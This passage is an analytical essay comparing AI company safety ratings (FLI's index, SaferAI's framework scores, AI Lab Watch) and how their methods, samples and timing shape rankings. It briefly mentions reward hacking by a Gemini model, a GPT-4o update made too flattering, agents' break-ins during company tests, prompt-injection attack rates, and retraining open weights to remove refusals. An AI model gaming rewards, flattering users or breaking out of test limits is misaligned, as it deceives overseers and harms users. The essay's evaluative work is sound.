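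When a rater must change its indicators, it can score every company on both the old and the new set for one edition. Statisticians do something similar when they change the basket of goods in a price index. Scoring both sets would have added work to a project that already took Wan and colleagues a year. FLI kept 35 indicators and added two in 2026, both in Current Harms. Its reviewers give one letter grade for the whole domain, so FLI can't calculate what the grades would have been without the additions and would have to ask the reviewers for a second grade.

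### When all the companies slip together

Ranking companies against each other can't show a general decline. Of the eight companies that FLI rated in both Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, seven lost points, and the average fell from 1.56 to 1.39. Alibaba Cloud's score fell from 0.98 to 0.87, yet it rose from eighth place to sixth because xAI and DeepSeek fell further.

Grading on a curve rewards a company for slipping less than its rivals. If all companies cut their safety work by the same amount, they save money and keep their grades. Several safety frameworks already let a company relax its safeguards when competitors have weaker ones, and a rater who graded on a curve would be making the same allowance. Supporters of relative grading can reply that any one company would gain by doing more than the rest, so a curve might equally lead companies to compete to improve. The transparency index offers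 discouraging evidence, since the five members of the Frontier Model Forum that Wan and colleagues scored all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues explain that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to be highly transparent.

The peer ceiling can also fall. An early version of OpenAI's framework set up a dedicated workstream to identify new categories of risk. According to Stelling and colleagues, no framework they assessed earns more than 10% for this. If the only company with a good practice drops it, the ceiling falls, and every other company moves closer to the ceiling without improving.

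A fixed checklist can catch this kind of retreat. When Google DeepMind revised its framework, it replaced the names of three internal oversight bodies with the phrase "appropriate governance function" and removed a threshold defined as doubling the pace of AI research. Stelling and colleagues lowered the company's scores on the affected criteria, and would have done so even if every other company had made the same changes.

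It is less clear whether an expert panel would be as steady. FLI's reviewers wrote in 2026 that the four leading companies had weakened their promises to pause, and one judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". In the same edition, Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from a C+ to a B-, and Meta's from a D+ to a C-. Improvements elsewhere may have outweighed the weaker promises, since reviewers praised Anthropic's arrangements for outside review and Meta's threat modelling. Anthropic's earlier score was 2.65, so a gain of 0.05 would have been enough for a B-. But the reviewers may also have come to expect less after seeing four companies retreat at once. FLI could test this by adding a few frameworks from earlier editions to the next set of grading sheets, without dates or company names where possible, and checking whether their grades change.

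## Can one rubric fairly cover open-weight, Chinese and smaller developers?

Even a standard that never changes can suit some companies better than others. Most raters' criteria fit a company like Anthropic or OpenAI, which keeps its best model on its own servers, makes public pledges about safety and has the staff to write them up. DeepSeek lets anyone download its best model and answers mainly to Chinese regulators. Cohere has a fraction of OpenAI's money and staff.

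### Who gets rated

For its index, the Future of Life Institute looks for companies that have deployed the most capable models, or that once did and still invest heavily in new ones. For the 2026 edition it used the 11 April 2026 rankings from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The institute also wants at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. That rule is probably why Mistral, the only European company, is included. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten of the April rankings, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its sustained investment in research.

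That exception matters to FLI's finding that inadequate safety is a global problem, which relies on a failing company in each region. Without DeepSeek, no Chinese company would have failed, and the average score would have been 1.38 across the remaining eight companies instead of 1.27. The European part of the finding is weaker still because it rests on one company. Arena's votes are also an imperfect guide to danger, because they record which answers people like, and a model could be very good at finding software flaws without being popular.

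SaferAI's sample has a different gap because Stelling and colleagues scored only companies with a published framework. That left out the six that had promised one in Seoul and not delivered, including Mistral and Z.ai, as well as Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had made no such promise. The sample therefore includes no Chinese company. This method is also more lenient toward a company that breaks its promise than one that publishes a weak framework, since Cohere's framework got 8% while Mistral got no score. If SaferAI had given the six missing frameworks 0%, the median would have been 13.5% instead of 18%. It could at least list those six companies at the bottom of the table.

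### Safeguards that need a server

Several common indicators are designed for developers that run their models themselves and give customers access over the internet. Some safeguards stop working once people run their own copies of an open-weight model.

| Safeguard | Model on the developer's servers | Downloaded copy | What a rater could ask instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage monitoring | The developer can spot misuse and ban accounts | The developer sees nothing | Did the company test for dangerous abilities before release? |
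| Protection against fine-tuning (further training by users) | Customers retrain the model on the developer's platform, with its filters in place | Users can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests | How much work does it take to remove the refusals? |
| Withdrawal | The developer can restore an older version or switch the model off | Copies stay in circulation | At what level of danger would the company stop publishing weights? |
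| Text watermarking | The developer adds a hidden pattern as the model chooses words | The user controls that step and can skip it | Does the company's own app mark its output? |

OpenAI used its power of withdrawal in 2025 to roll back a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering. In September 2025, monitoring allowed Anthropic to detect what it described as a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code to attempt break-ins at about thirty targets. Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and published a report. If the group had used a downloaded model, the model's developer would have had no usage to monitor.

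FLI lists this episode in the incident record it compiled on Anthropic, so a company's ability to see misuse can lengthen its record. Seeing misuse can also make a company look negligent. After an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in 2026, reports emerged that twelve OpenAI employees had flagged the suspect's conversations with ChatGPT, and that OpenAI had banned the account but rejected their advice to tell the police. Developers of open-weight models get no such warnings about copies that other people run privately, so incident records favour them, at least for harm done with those copies.

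The fine-tuning indicator counts against open-weight developers. FLI found that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had released the weights of their frontier models without tamper-resistant safeguards. The other six companies keep their best models private, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba Cloud and xAI have published weights for less capable ones. FLI also has a privacy indicator that counts published weights in a company's favour, because a hospital or law firm can then run the model without sending anyone its data. Both indicators are in the Current Harms domain, so a reviewer who weights them equally would let a privacy benefit cancel a security risk, even though the people who benefit may not be the people at risk.

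Benchmarks raise another problem because they test a model as its developer shipped it. On AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses requests that break government rules or company policies, Z.ai's GLM 5.1 scored 0.94, the highest of the eight models tested and just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 0.93. Such a score is useful evidence of what the public can do with a hosted model, but a poor guide to what a determined criminal can do with a model whose weights are published, since the criminal can retrain it first. A rater could run the benchmark on the original model and again after a fixed amount of retraining, then publish both scores.

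### Does open release deserve a penalty?

This dispute goes back at least to the launch of AI Lab Watch in 2024. One critic objected that Stein-Perlman's deployment category penalised companies for releasing weights, which wasn't clearly harmful at the time. The critic pointed out that Meta already held back many image and video models because of deepfakes, and so was weighing costs and benefits case by case. Another commenter thought a company with an excellent process for deciding what to release should satisfy the category, but found that the detailed criteria still required specific countermeasures.

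Stein-Perlman agreed that the criteria were flawed and mostly didn't work for companies behind the frontier. He suggested giving credit to a company that shows it is ready to adopt a measure, such as checking customers' identities, once its models reach a set level of danger. But this lets companies earn points for measures they have only said they will adopt. The commenter who had raised the original problem thought plans shouldn't count for security, and that a company should have to demonstrate that it can protect its weights.

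The case for penalizing open release is that it permanently removes safeguards. Stelling and colleagues explain that an unchanged model can become more dangerous after release because people find new attacks and build better tools around it. Once a developer has published the weights, it can't respond by strengthening its filters, as it could with a hosted model, so it has to leave a wider margin for error when it decides to release.

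That argument is strong for highly capable models but weak for the many that add little to what criminals can already do. A fair indicator would therefore depend on what the model can do without its refusals. Anthropic and Meta run some of their dangerous-capability tests on "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual training to refuse harmful requests. This is the realistic version of an open-weight model to test, because users can make one themselves. DeepSeek and Mistral reported no such tests for their flagship models. Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a benchmark that measures whether an AI system can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. FLI noted that the result wasn't part of any risk assessment. A company that publishes both a model's hacking score and its weights should have to explain why the combination is safe.

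Openness also has benefits that a rating can miss. One of FLI's Existential Safety indicators gives credit for helping outside safety researchers, including by giving them access to models. Publishing weights gives everyone that access, without requiring them to apply or have their findings approved. A rubric that deducts marks for criminal misuse of open weights should also give credit for the research they allow.

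### Chinese law as evidence about Chinese companies

American companies make many voluntary safety commitments, while Chinese companies face more binding rules and government standards. The Future of Life Institute gives its reviewers a summary of the Chinese system so that they don't judge Chinese companies only by the documents an American company would publish. The summary sorts the rules by how binding they are.

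| Kind of rule | Example | What a company risks by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| National laws and regulations | Interim measures on generative AI services (2023) | Fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, suspension, removal from app stores, criminal charges |
| Local regulations | Shanghai and Shenzhen rules to promote the AI industry (2022) | Mostly the loss of subsidies, computing vouchers or places in pilot schemes |
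| Recommended technical standards | GB/T 45654-2025, on security requirements for generative AI | No separate penalty, but regulators use the standards to judge compliance with binding rules |
| Drafts | Shanghai's draft standard for evaluating the safety of multimodal models | Nothing yet, though drafts indicate what future rules may require |
| Policy guidance | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Loss of official support |

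GB/T 45654-2025 is a voluntary standard, but most companies have good reason to follow it because it sets out a method for the security assessment they need under the 2023 measures. A Chinese company might take even a draft standard more seriously than an American company takes its own pledge. FLI leaves the reviewers to decide which is more reliable.

A company chooses what to pledge and usually publishes it, so a rater can compare the pledge with what the company does. In a legally required filing, the government chooses the questions and can punish a company that doesn't answer, but a rater may know only that the company had to file. That requirement is a reason to expect good conduct, but it doesn't show that any particular company behaved well.

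FLI's watermarking sheet gave DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a single "Yes", citing China's national standard and the government's enforcement efforts but no evidence from the companies' products. Chinese rules require providers to put visible labels on AI-generated content that could mislead people and to identify themselves in hidden data in each file. The enforcement suggests that some companies had been breaking these rules, so the rules alone don't show that these three comply. The standard also doesn't require a hidden watermark in the content itself. FLI gave OpenAI a "No" for image watermarking, although OpenAI also adds hidden data to its image files. The visible labels may justify the difference, but the sheet describes only a legal duty for the Chinese companies, while it describes a working feature for OpenAI.

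Published enforcement decisions are much more useful to a rater than the text of a law because they give evidence about particular companies. Chinese law, for example, forbids providers to collect unnecessary personal information, but China's National Cyber Security Information Centre named Z.ai's chatbot, Qingyan, for collecting more than its users had authorised.

### What the summary changed

Nobody can measure the summary's effect on the grades, because FLI didn't collect grades from reviewers who hadn't read it. The summary can't have helped the three Chinese companies much in Risk Assessment, where they all got an F. According to the summary, no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses frontier AI risks. Shanghai's draft standard lists several dangerous abilities, including help with biological weapons, deception and self-replication, but its testing requirements focus on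 cyberattacks. Shenzhen requires advance assessment of high-risk applications, but its regulation doesn't cover the three companies' models, which come from Beijing and Zhejiang.

FLI says that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect the Chinese regulatory environment "rather than independent safety leadership". But the same law applies to all three, and Z.ai's 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud's 0.87 are almost twice DeepSeek's 0.47. If the law added the same amount to each company's score, and DeepSeek lost none of that through its own failings, the law could account for at most 0.47 points, a little over half of Z.ai's score. The rest would have to come from differences between the companies. Reviewers did credit Z.ai with building some safety research into its products, and Alibaba Cloud with having safety work in both its model team and the wider company's security team.

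Whether compliance deserves less credit than initiative depends on what the reader wants to know. A company's reason for labeling an image doesn't matter to someone checking whether the label is there, but it should matter a great deal to someone who wants to know how the company will handle a danger that no law covers. The reviewers had this second question in mind when they called leaving existential safety entirely to the government "complete passivity".

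If FLI gives Chinese companies less credit for practices the law requires, it should do the same for Western ones. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework defines a systemic risk partly as one that could kill more than 50 people in a single incident or cause $1 billion in damage, almost exactly the thresholds in California's SB 53. FLI observes that five Western companies published or updated their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. A rater could tag each practice as legally required or voluntary, wherever the company is based. The tags would also show which practices a company might drop if a government repealed a law.

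### Indicators with a home region

Some of FLI's indicators are easier for Western companies to satisfy. Two of the ten in Information Sharing are whether a company reported to the G7's Hiroshima AI Process and whether it signed the EU's Code of Practice. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the EU. If a reviewer weighted all ten indicators equally, getting an A rather than an F on these two would raise a company's overall score by about 0.13 points (0.2 × 4.0 ÷ 6).

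DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have all signed a Chinese set of AI safety commitments, under which companies should define "realistic safety risk baselines" and test their security regularly. Information Sharing has no separate indicator for them. The commitments appear in the evidence for Safety Frameworks, where the companies got some credit for signing, although one reviewer considered such commitments "generic". A neutral indicator would record whether a company had joined any serious international or national scheme and grade what the scheme required.

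The military indicator may instead favour Chinese companies. Western companies announce many of their defence partnerships, so reviewers have contracts and policies to criticise. For the Chinese companies, they have American allegations of support for China's armed forces, which Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny. The reviewers explicitly weighed military work only in Anthropic's case. They can't assume that a rival government's allegations are true, but an indicator that relies on companies' own announcements will mainly count against those that disclose their military work.

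### Should a small company face the same bar?

FLI's grading scales are meant to apply the same expectations to companies of any size or location. The best argument for this is that an AI-assisted attack harms its victims just as much if the model came from a small company. The argument against is cost. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, even their lightest audit would take 3% to 6% of a start-up's $10 million budget but almost none of Google's.

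A rater that wants to adjust for size needs a measure of it. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for a "large frontier developer", which it defines by the computing power used in training (more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations) and by annual revenue (more than $500 million). Each measure has a weakness:

- Revenue is a fair guide to what a company can afford, but a start-up with little revenue can still publish a dangerous model.
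- Computing power is known before anyone tests the model. It doesn't capture everything that makes a model capable, since later fine-tuning and better tools can add a lot.
- Capability is closest to the actual danger, but someone has to test for it, and a company that runs no tests could claim that the stricter rules don't apply.

Capability is the best of these criteria if companies can't get the lighter standard by not testing their models. The rater could treat any model near the top of a leaderboard as dangerous until tests show otherwise, and apply the lighter standard to companies that are clearly behind. Revenue could then determine how a company may meet a requirement, but not whether it has to.

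Such flexibility would help with some of SaferAI's criteria. A start-up can easily promise not to interfere with outside evaluators, but a separate internal audit department, a management risk committee and a central risk office suit a much larger organisation. Stelling and colleagues gave Cohere 25% on the criterion for an executive risk officer because its chief executive delegates authority over risk to the chief scientist. That arrangement might work well enough in a small company if someone outside checked the decisions.

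### Leaders outside the frontier

Companies outside the frontier have the top score on 16 of SaferAI's criteria, which suggests that they can meet demanding standards. Even Cohere, which came last overall, scored highest for its process of ranking risks by likelihood and severity. Naver, the South Korean internet company, got 90% both for specifying how often it would test its models and for giving its board the final say on risk.

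But the figure of 16 is a poor measure of small companies. Stelling and colleagues chose the five frontier companies by the capability of their models, so the other seven include Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA. Amazon has the highest score for describing security measures, 74%, which isn't surprising since it runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses. The three large companies average 17% overall, while the start-ups Magic and Cohere average less than 10%.

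Large, established companies may also lose marks under a rubric based on the practices of newer ones. When AI Lab Watch launched, a critic argued that companies such as Microsoft and Google had years of experience protecting valuable data, and more internal constraints on their leaders than start-ups have. Yet Microsoft and Amazon scored 25% and 21% for governance in SaferAI's ratings, compared with 49% for Anthropic. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the older companies may not have translated their existing governance into their frameworks, or that AI may need different practices. If the first explanation is right, a rater could accept a reference to an existing corporate process, as long as the company showed that it covers decisions about AI.

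The most awkward case is G42, which came third with 24% after SaferAI helped write its framework. Even if the scores are honest, they could reflect that help, because people who know what a rater looks for can make sure the document contains it. G42's results only partly fit this explanation. It scored 38% for governance, second only to Anthropic, but 17% for risk identification and 18% for risk analysis, close to the median for both.

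G42's framework also affects how the other companies look, because it helps set the peer ceiling. G42 scores 90% for its management risk committee, and the next best score is Meta's 25%. Without G42, the ceiling for the four decision-making criteria, weighted equally, would fall from 79% to about 63%. Part of SaferAI's evidence that companies could do better therefore comes from a document that SaferAI helped write. Companies that want to improve can still copy the committee, but SaferAI should have someone outside the organisation score G42's framework, and should publish the ceiling with and without it.

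## What exactly should be rated, and how often?

SaferAI's 24% for G42 is a score for the company's safety framework, a document. The Future of Life Institute's 1.32 for Meta covers a company that runs social networks as well as an AI laboratory, and its 2.01 for Google DeepMind nominally covers one division of Google. Readers tend to treat all three as the company's safety score, but they go out of date for different reasons. A rater has to redo a framework score when the company rewrites the framework, and a model score when a new model replaces the old one.

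| Rated unit | Example | Main advantage | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent company | FLI's grade for Meta | Includes the people who can overrule a safety team | Mixes in businesses that have little to do with AI |
| AI division | FLI's grade for Google DeepMind | Closest to the people who build the models | The parent often decides on lobbying and contracts |
| Model | Gray Swan's tracker | Anyone with access can repeat the tests | How the company makes decisions, and the models it keeps to itself |
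| Framework document | SaferAI's percentages | Everyone can read the same text | Whether the company follows it |
| Single deployment | Common Sense Media's reviews of AI products for children | Closest to real users | The same model in other hands |

### Google's conduct, Google DeepMind's grade

The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) reviewers held Google DeepMind responsible for much that happened elsewhere. They counted lawsuits over deaths and self-harm linked to Character.ai, a separate chatbot start-up, under Current Harms, and employees' dissent over military contracts under Governance & Accountability. FLI also advises Google DeepMind to bring its public-policy positions into line with its leaders' safety commitments, although Google, not Google DeepMind, belongs to the trade association that opposed Illinois's audit law.

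Leaving out Google's conduct probably wouldn't change the ranking. Google DeepMind is 0.27 points behind OpenAI overall, or 1.62 points summed across the six domains. If the objections to Google affected only Current Harms, Governance & Accountability and Information Sharing, Google DeepMind would have to gain more than half a letter grade in each of them to catch OpenAI.

The best reason to grade Google as a whole is that it can overrule Google DeepMind. FLI couldn't tell which internal body could halt a release independently of executive leadership. One of the three oversight bodies named in version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, the Trust & Compliance Council, belonged to Google. If raters ignored the parent company, it could protect its laboratory's grade by making unpopular decisions outside the laboratory. But a grade is most useful to people who can act on it, and a researcher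 at Google DeepMind can improve a test for bioweapons knowledge but can't change Google's position on a state law.

FLI grades Meta under the parent company's name but puts much of Google's record under the laboratory's name. It could at least be consistent, which it could easily do by renaming the laboratory's column "Google". Marking each piece of evidence with the part of the company that made the decision would be more informative.

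A parent company can also raise a developer's score. Stelling and colleagues gave Microsoft 50% for internal audit, the highest mark of the twelve companies, because its AI framework falls under the corporation's general governance procedures, which include internal audits. They couldn't tell whether those audits would examine AI risks or only check that staff had followed procedure.

Companies also change their names and owners between editions. *AISN #77*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), attributes the model Grok 4.5 to SpaceXAI, two weeks after FLI graded its developer as xAI. If different executives now control the laboratory, a trend arrow between editions may compare two managements.

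### One company, many models

A company grade hides differences between the company's models. Gray Swan tested models for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes. Google's models had the two best results. According to iAfrica, attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time, and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% of the time. But another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had the 62.8% rate of reward hacking. These tests measure different things, so they don't show that Argon is safer overall, but they are still more useful than FLI's C to a customer who has to pick a model. eWeek similarly described FLI's index as better for judging vendors than for ranking products.

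Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another rating of individual models in December. It combines four public evaluations with a new one that checks whether a model still refuses harmful requests when users try common tricks. The rating also measures whether models answer harmless questions, so a model can't get a good score by refusing everything.

Even "the model" can be ambiguous. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos model to only a few trusted organisations, as NDTV reported, and in June it released Fable 5, which FLI describes as a safeguarded successor. OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at first, at the US government's request. A test of the public version can inform a hospital that wants to buy it, but the version that selected partners use may have different safeguards.

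### Models that no rater can test

Companies use new models internally before releasing them, and they never release some models. Public raters can't run benchmarks on unreleased models. These may be the most dangerous models a company has, because staff can use them with fewer restrictions and for sensitive work such as AI research. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in the summer of 2026 happened during the companies' own tests.

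The Future of Life Institute grades Risk Assessment on each company's current flagship model. Its survey questions on internal use and its indicator on internal monitoring let reviewers grade a company's procedures, but not its unreleased models. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use, saying the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The Future of Life Institute concluded that this period goes largely unassessed and recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks before broad internal use begins.

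OpenAI's answer also shows why a rater shouldn't simply mark down the one company that replied. A rater could instead ask every company when its staff began using a model widely and when outsiders finished testing it. Companies could report the gap between the two dates without revealing anything about the model. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to cover internal deployments in their frameworks, so companies have little basis for objecting that the subject is out of scope.

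### Which document is the policy?

Raters who decide to score a document must still choose which one. By December 2025 Anthropic had two candidates: version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, and the new Frontier Compliance Framework. Stelling and colleagues scored the Responsible Scaling Policy because it was more comprehensive.

Their own arguments don't clearly favour that choice. They rate frameworks partly because these are formal commitments, and a document that a company writes to comply with the law should count as one at least as much. Scoring both documents and keeping the better mark on each criterion could only raise Anthropic's score or leave it at 34%. But that would reward a company for publishing more, which SaferAI wanted to avoid. It could also give Anthropic credit for a firm promise in one document that it had qualified in the other. It would be fairer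 to read all the policies that apply to the same models together and use the weaker wording wherever they conflict.

In February 2026, after SaferAI's assessment had closed but before FLI's reviewers graded the company, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3, which dropped the company's commitment to pause unilaterally. FLI's B- for Anthropic's Safety Frameworks and SaferAI's 34% therefore apply to different texts, so comparing them doesn't show whether the raters agree. Printing the version number beside each score would prevent this mistake. Raters should expect new versions, since METR lists plans for periodic revision among the common elements of these policies.

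### From 11 April to 7 July

The Summer 2026 index took almost three months to produce. FLI chose companies from the Arena rankings of 11 April, sent its survey on 20 April, stopped collecting evidence on 3 June and published the grades on 7 July (민).

Each deadline excluded some developments. DeepSeek released its V4 model after the April cut-off, so V4 could not count towards the company's inclusion in the index. Anthropic's Fable 5 and the US order to suspend it came after 3 June. FLI discusses both in its introduction, but neither was in the reviewers' grading sheets. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to the public two days after publication, and xAI and Meta had also released new models by 21 July.

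A rating's age depends on how long it takes to produce and how long readers must wait for the next one. If *L* is the time between the end of evidence collection and publication, and *T* is the time between editions, then the newest evidence behind the current grade has an average age of

$$L + \frac{T}{2}$$

and is *L* + *T* old just before the next edition. For FLI, *L* was 34 days. With *T* at half a year, the average is about 125 days and the maximum about 216. By Epoch AI's count, the lead in AI capability changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or roughly every 50 days. A reader who looks up FLI's grades on a random day would therefore be two or three changes of lead behind. Publishing every three months would cut the average age by 45 days, while grading everything within a week would save only 27.

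A new model doesn't make the whole grade obsolete, however. A company's legal structure and whistleblowing policy, for example, usually outlast several models. The FLI indicators that depend most on the model are the six in Risk Assessment and the four benchmarks in Current Harms. These make up about 24% of the overall grade if reviewers weight indicators equally within each domain.

By November the model evidence was well out of date. The commentator Zvi's weekly review, *AI #195*, discussed Anthropic's Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and new models from Google and Alibaba. On 2 December, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) still listed the Summer 2026 index among its recent projects. FLI dates SaferAI's latest update to July 2026, so the 34% score for Anthropic in the paper by Stelling and colleagues may no longer be SaferAI's current one. Neither rater appears to have published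 a newer edition by early December.

### What happens to a score when the wording changes

SaferAI rescored two companies that revised their frameworks during its assessment. xAI replaced its February 2025 draft in August, and Google DeepMind moved from version 2.0 to 3.0. Stelling and colleagues redid the affected criteria and rechecked the other companies' scores for consistency. These are some of the clauses that lowered scores:

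| Company | Earlier text | Later text | What scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside teams would test its safeguards | xAI "may" give such teams unredacted versions of its publications | Outside checks on safeguards, tests and audits |
| xAI | It would notify law enforcement immediately | It "may notify" law enforcement | Escalation and information sharing |
| Google DeepMind | Four named sources of evidence for monitoring after release | "Post-market monitoring" | Checks that safeguards still work |
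| Google DeepMind | Its safety case "will be updated" | It "may be updated if deemed necessary" | Checks that safeguards still work |
| Google DeepMind | Two hacking thresholds with numerical benchmarks | One shared definition | Danger thresholds and risk tolerance |
| Google DeepMind | No provision about competitors | A small increase in risk relative to competitors can help justify a release | Risk tolerance |

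A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Replacing "will" with "may" removes an outsider's grounds for complaint if Google DeepMind never updates the argument.

These changes barely show up in the total scores. SaferAI's earlier round of framework scores, released on 17 July 2025 (a date inferred from Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025)), also used 65 criteria. Between that round and the later paper, xAI fell from 18% to 16% and Google DeepMind stayed at 20%. Google DeepMind probably gained elsewhere what it lost on these clauses, since in the later paper it is the only company whose framework covers all four risk areas SaferAI looks for.

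Anthropic's score also fell, from 35% to 34%, although its policy dates from May 2025 and SaferAI presumably read the same version both times. If an unchanged policy can lose a point through rescoring, a two-point fall isn't strong evidence that xAI's policy got worse. The individual clauses are better evidence, which is a good reason to publish scores for each criterion as well as the total.

A company that weakens its published commitments may not have weakened its practice. Stelling and colleagues point out that it might simplify its public document while tightening its internal rules, or might have learned that its first commitment was badly designed. Outsiders can't distinguish these cases unless the company explains the change. Anthropic published extensive reasoning with version 3, which Stelling and colleagues treat as proof that companies can explain such changes. An explanation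 shouldn't restore the lost marks, since the commitment is gone either way, but a rater could record whether the company gave one.

### Editions, running updates and triggers

A fixed edition judges every company on evidence up to the same date and gives journalists a reason to cover it. FLI's panel of seven volunteers would struggle to work any other way, because it can't regrade nine companies every time one of them releases a model. But companies that know the schedule can time their changes around it. A company that weakened its framework on 4 June 2026 would have kept its old grade until the next edition, and one planning an improvement had good reason to publish it by 3 June.

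Continuous updating closes that gap, but readers can lose track of what a score meant on a given day. Artificial Analysis handles this sensibly by keeping the original results in its launch article and adding new models to a separate leaderboard. Continuous ratings also depend on someone keeping them up. After AI Lab Watch went dormant, FLI itself had to add later publications to its list of safety research. An abandoned tracker can look current for months unless every score has a date.

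SaferAI's rescoring is closer to an update triggered by events. This approach works well for documents, because a new version has a definite date and affects identifiable criteria. It works less well for incidents, because a rater that responded to every headline would regrade the companies with the most press coverage far more often than others.

A model can also need a new rating when nobody has released anything new. Microsoft promises to re-evaluate its models at least every six months because fine-tuning and better tools can make an existing model more capable. A rater could test models at the same interval, rescore frameworks whenever a company publishes a new version, and review governance once a year. Twice a year, it could combine the latest scores into a dated edition. Each score would also show its own date, because a single publication date hides that some evidence is much older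 than the rest.

### Thirty-five indicators, then thirty-seven

Raters also change their methods between editions, which can alter a company's score even if the company changes nothing. SaferAI gave Anthropic and Google DeepMind lower scores in July 2025 than in October 2024, but in between it had stopped counting system cards and research papers. The lower scores may reflect this change in method more than any change at the companies. SaferAI now says it will keep its method fixed so that it can track changes over time.

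The two indicators that the Future of Life Institute added in 2026, on major incidents and on military use, brought its total from 35 to 37 and Current Harms from seven to nine. Suppose a company averaged 2.0 on the seven old indicators in both editions and got an F on the two new ones. With equal weights, its domain score would drop to

$$\frac{7 \times 2.0 + 2 \times 0}{9} \approx 1.56$$

and its overall score would fall by 0.07, a sixth of the difference. Google DeepMind's overall score fell by exactly that much between the two editions. The new indicators may not be the cause, since reviewers had already counted some serious incidents in the winter, but nobody can rule it out from the published grades.

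The same arithmetic can also show when new indicators don't fully explain a lower grade. DeepSeek scored 1.67 for Current Harms in Winter 2025 and got a D- in Summer 2026, which means less than 1.0 if FLI rounds down. If indicators are weighted equally and DeepSeek's performance on the old ones had stayed the same, two Fs on the new ones would have lowered its score only to 1.30. At least 0.3 points of the fall must then have come from something else, such as worse benchmark results or stricter reviewers.

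An indicator can keep its name while what it measures changes. For the 2026 survey, FLI rewrote two questions to ask about outside testers' financial ties, governance ties and commercial dependence on the company. Reviewers then criticised the payments that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer their testers. Those arrangements may have existed for years, so a lower mark for outside testing could result from the improved questions even if the companies' practices hadn't changed.

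Existential Safety grades are easier to compare because FLI added no indicators there. The best grade rose from a D in Winter 2025, as The Independent reported, to a D+ in Summer 2026. That may be a real improvement, but it is a single step on the scale, and the panel had changed too.

FLI could have published the incident and military evidence in 2026 without counting it toward the grades until the next edition. Companies would have had six months' notice, and the summer's grades would have stayed closer to the winter's. But for half a year, the grades would not have reflected the new evidence on wrongful deaths and military use. When a new indicator concerns harm on that scale, it makes more sense to count it at once and publish a second grade that keeps the editions comparable.

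## How much of a company's rank comes from the method?

A company's rank can also change from one rater to another. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but they note that AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. FLI also puts Google DeepMind ahead, by 2.01 to 1.32.

Timing doesn't explain this, because all three raters had scores out in July 2025. The ranks in brackets cover only the five companies that all three rated.

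| Company | SaferAI, frameworks only | AI Lab Watch | FLI, Summer 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% (1) | 27% (1) | 2.64 (1) |
| OpenAI | 33% (2) | 17% (3) | 2.10 (2) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% (4) | 21% (2) | 1.76 (3) |
| Meta | 22% (3) | 5% (4) | 1.06 (5) |
| xAI | 18% (5) | 3% (5) | 1.23 (4) |

Anthropic comes first in every column. Google DeepMind is second, third or fourth, so its rank depends on the method more than Anthropic's does.

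### Where SaferAI's one point comes from

SaferAI scores only the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that Meta's framework models risks more explicitly and describes monitoring after release in more detail, while Google DeepMind's uses more hedged wording. For example, Meta got 75% for describing its risk tolerance in words because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, while Google DeepMind got 10% because it refers to "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it.

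These strengths don't add up to a lead by themselves, as the scores for the four dimensions show:

| Dimension | Meta | Google DeepMind | Effect on Meta's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 23% | 22% | +0.25 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 27% | 21% | +1.50 |
| Risk treatment | 20% | 27% | −1.75 |
| Risk governance | 15% | 12% | +0.75 |
| Average | 21.25% | 20.5% | +0.75 |

The differences in the first three dimensions cancel out, since each company's scores there add up to 70. Without governance, both would average 23.3%, give or take half a point for rounding. Meta's lead comes entirely from governance, where both companies scored below the median of 20%.

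Two criteria are enough to produce Meta's lead over Google DeepMind. Meta scored 25% on having a risk committee because its framework mentions a specific leadership team, while Google DeepMind scored 0%. Under the weights that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2025, that criterion counts for 1/64 of the total, so the difference is worth 0.39 points. Meta also scored 75% on its go/no-go decisions, against what appears to be 50% for Google DeepMind, which adds another 0.39 points. If a scorer had decided that a leadership team isn't a risk committee, Meta's lead would have halved.

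The ranking also depends on the weights. Google DeepMind would be ahead if risk treatment counted for more than about 32% of the total and the other three dimensions shared the rest equally.

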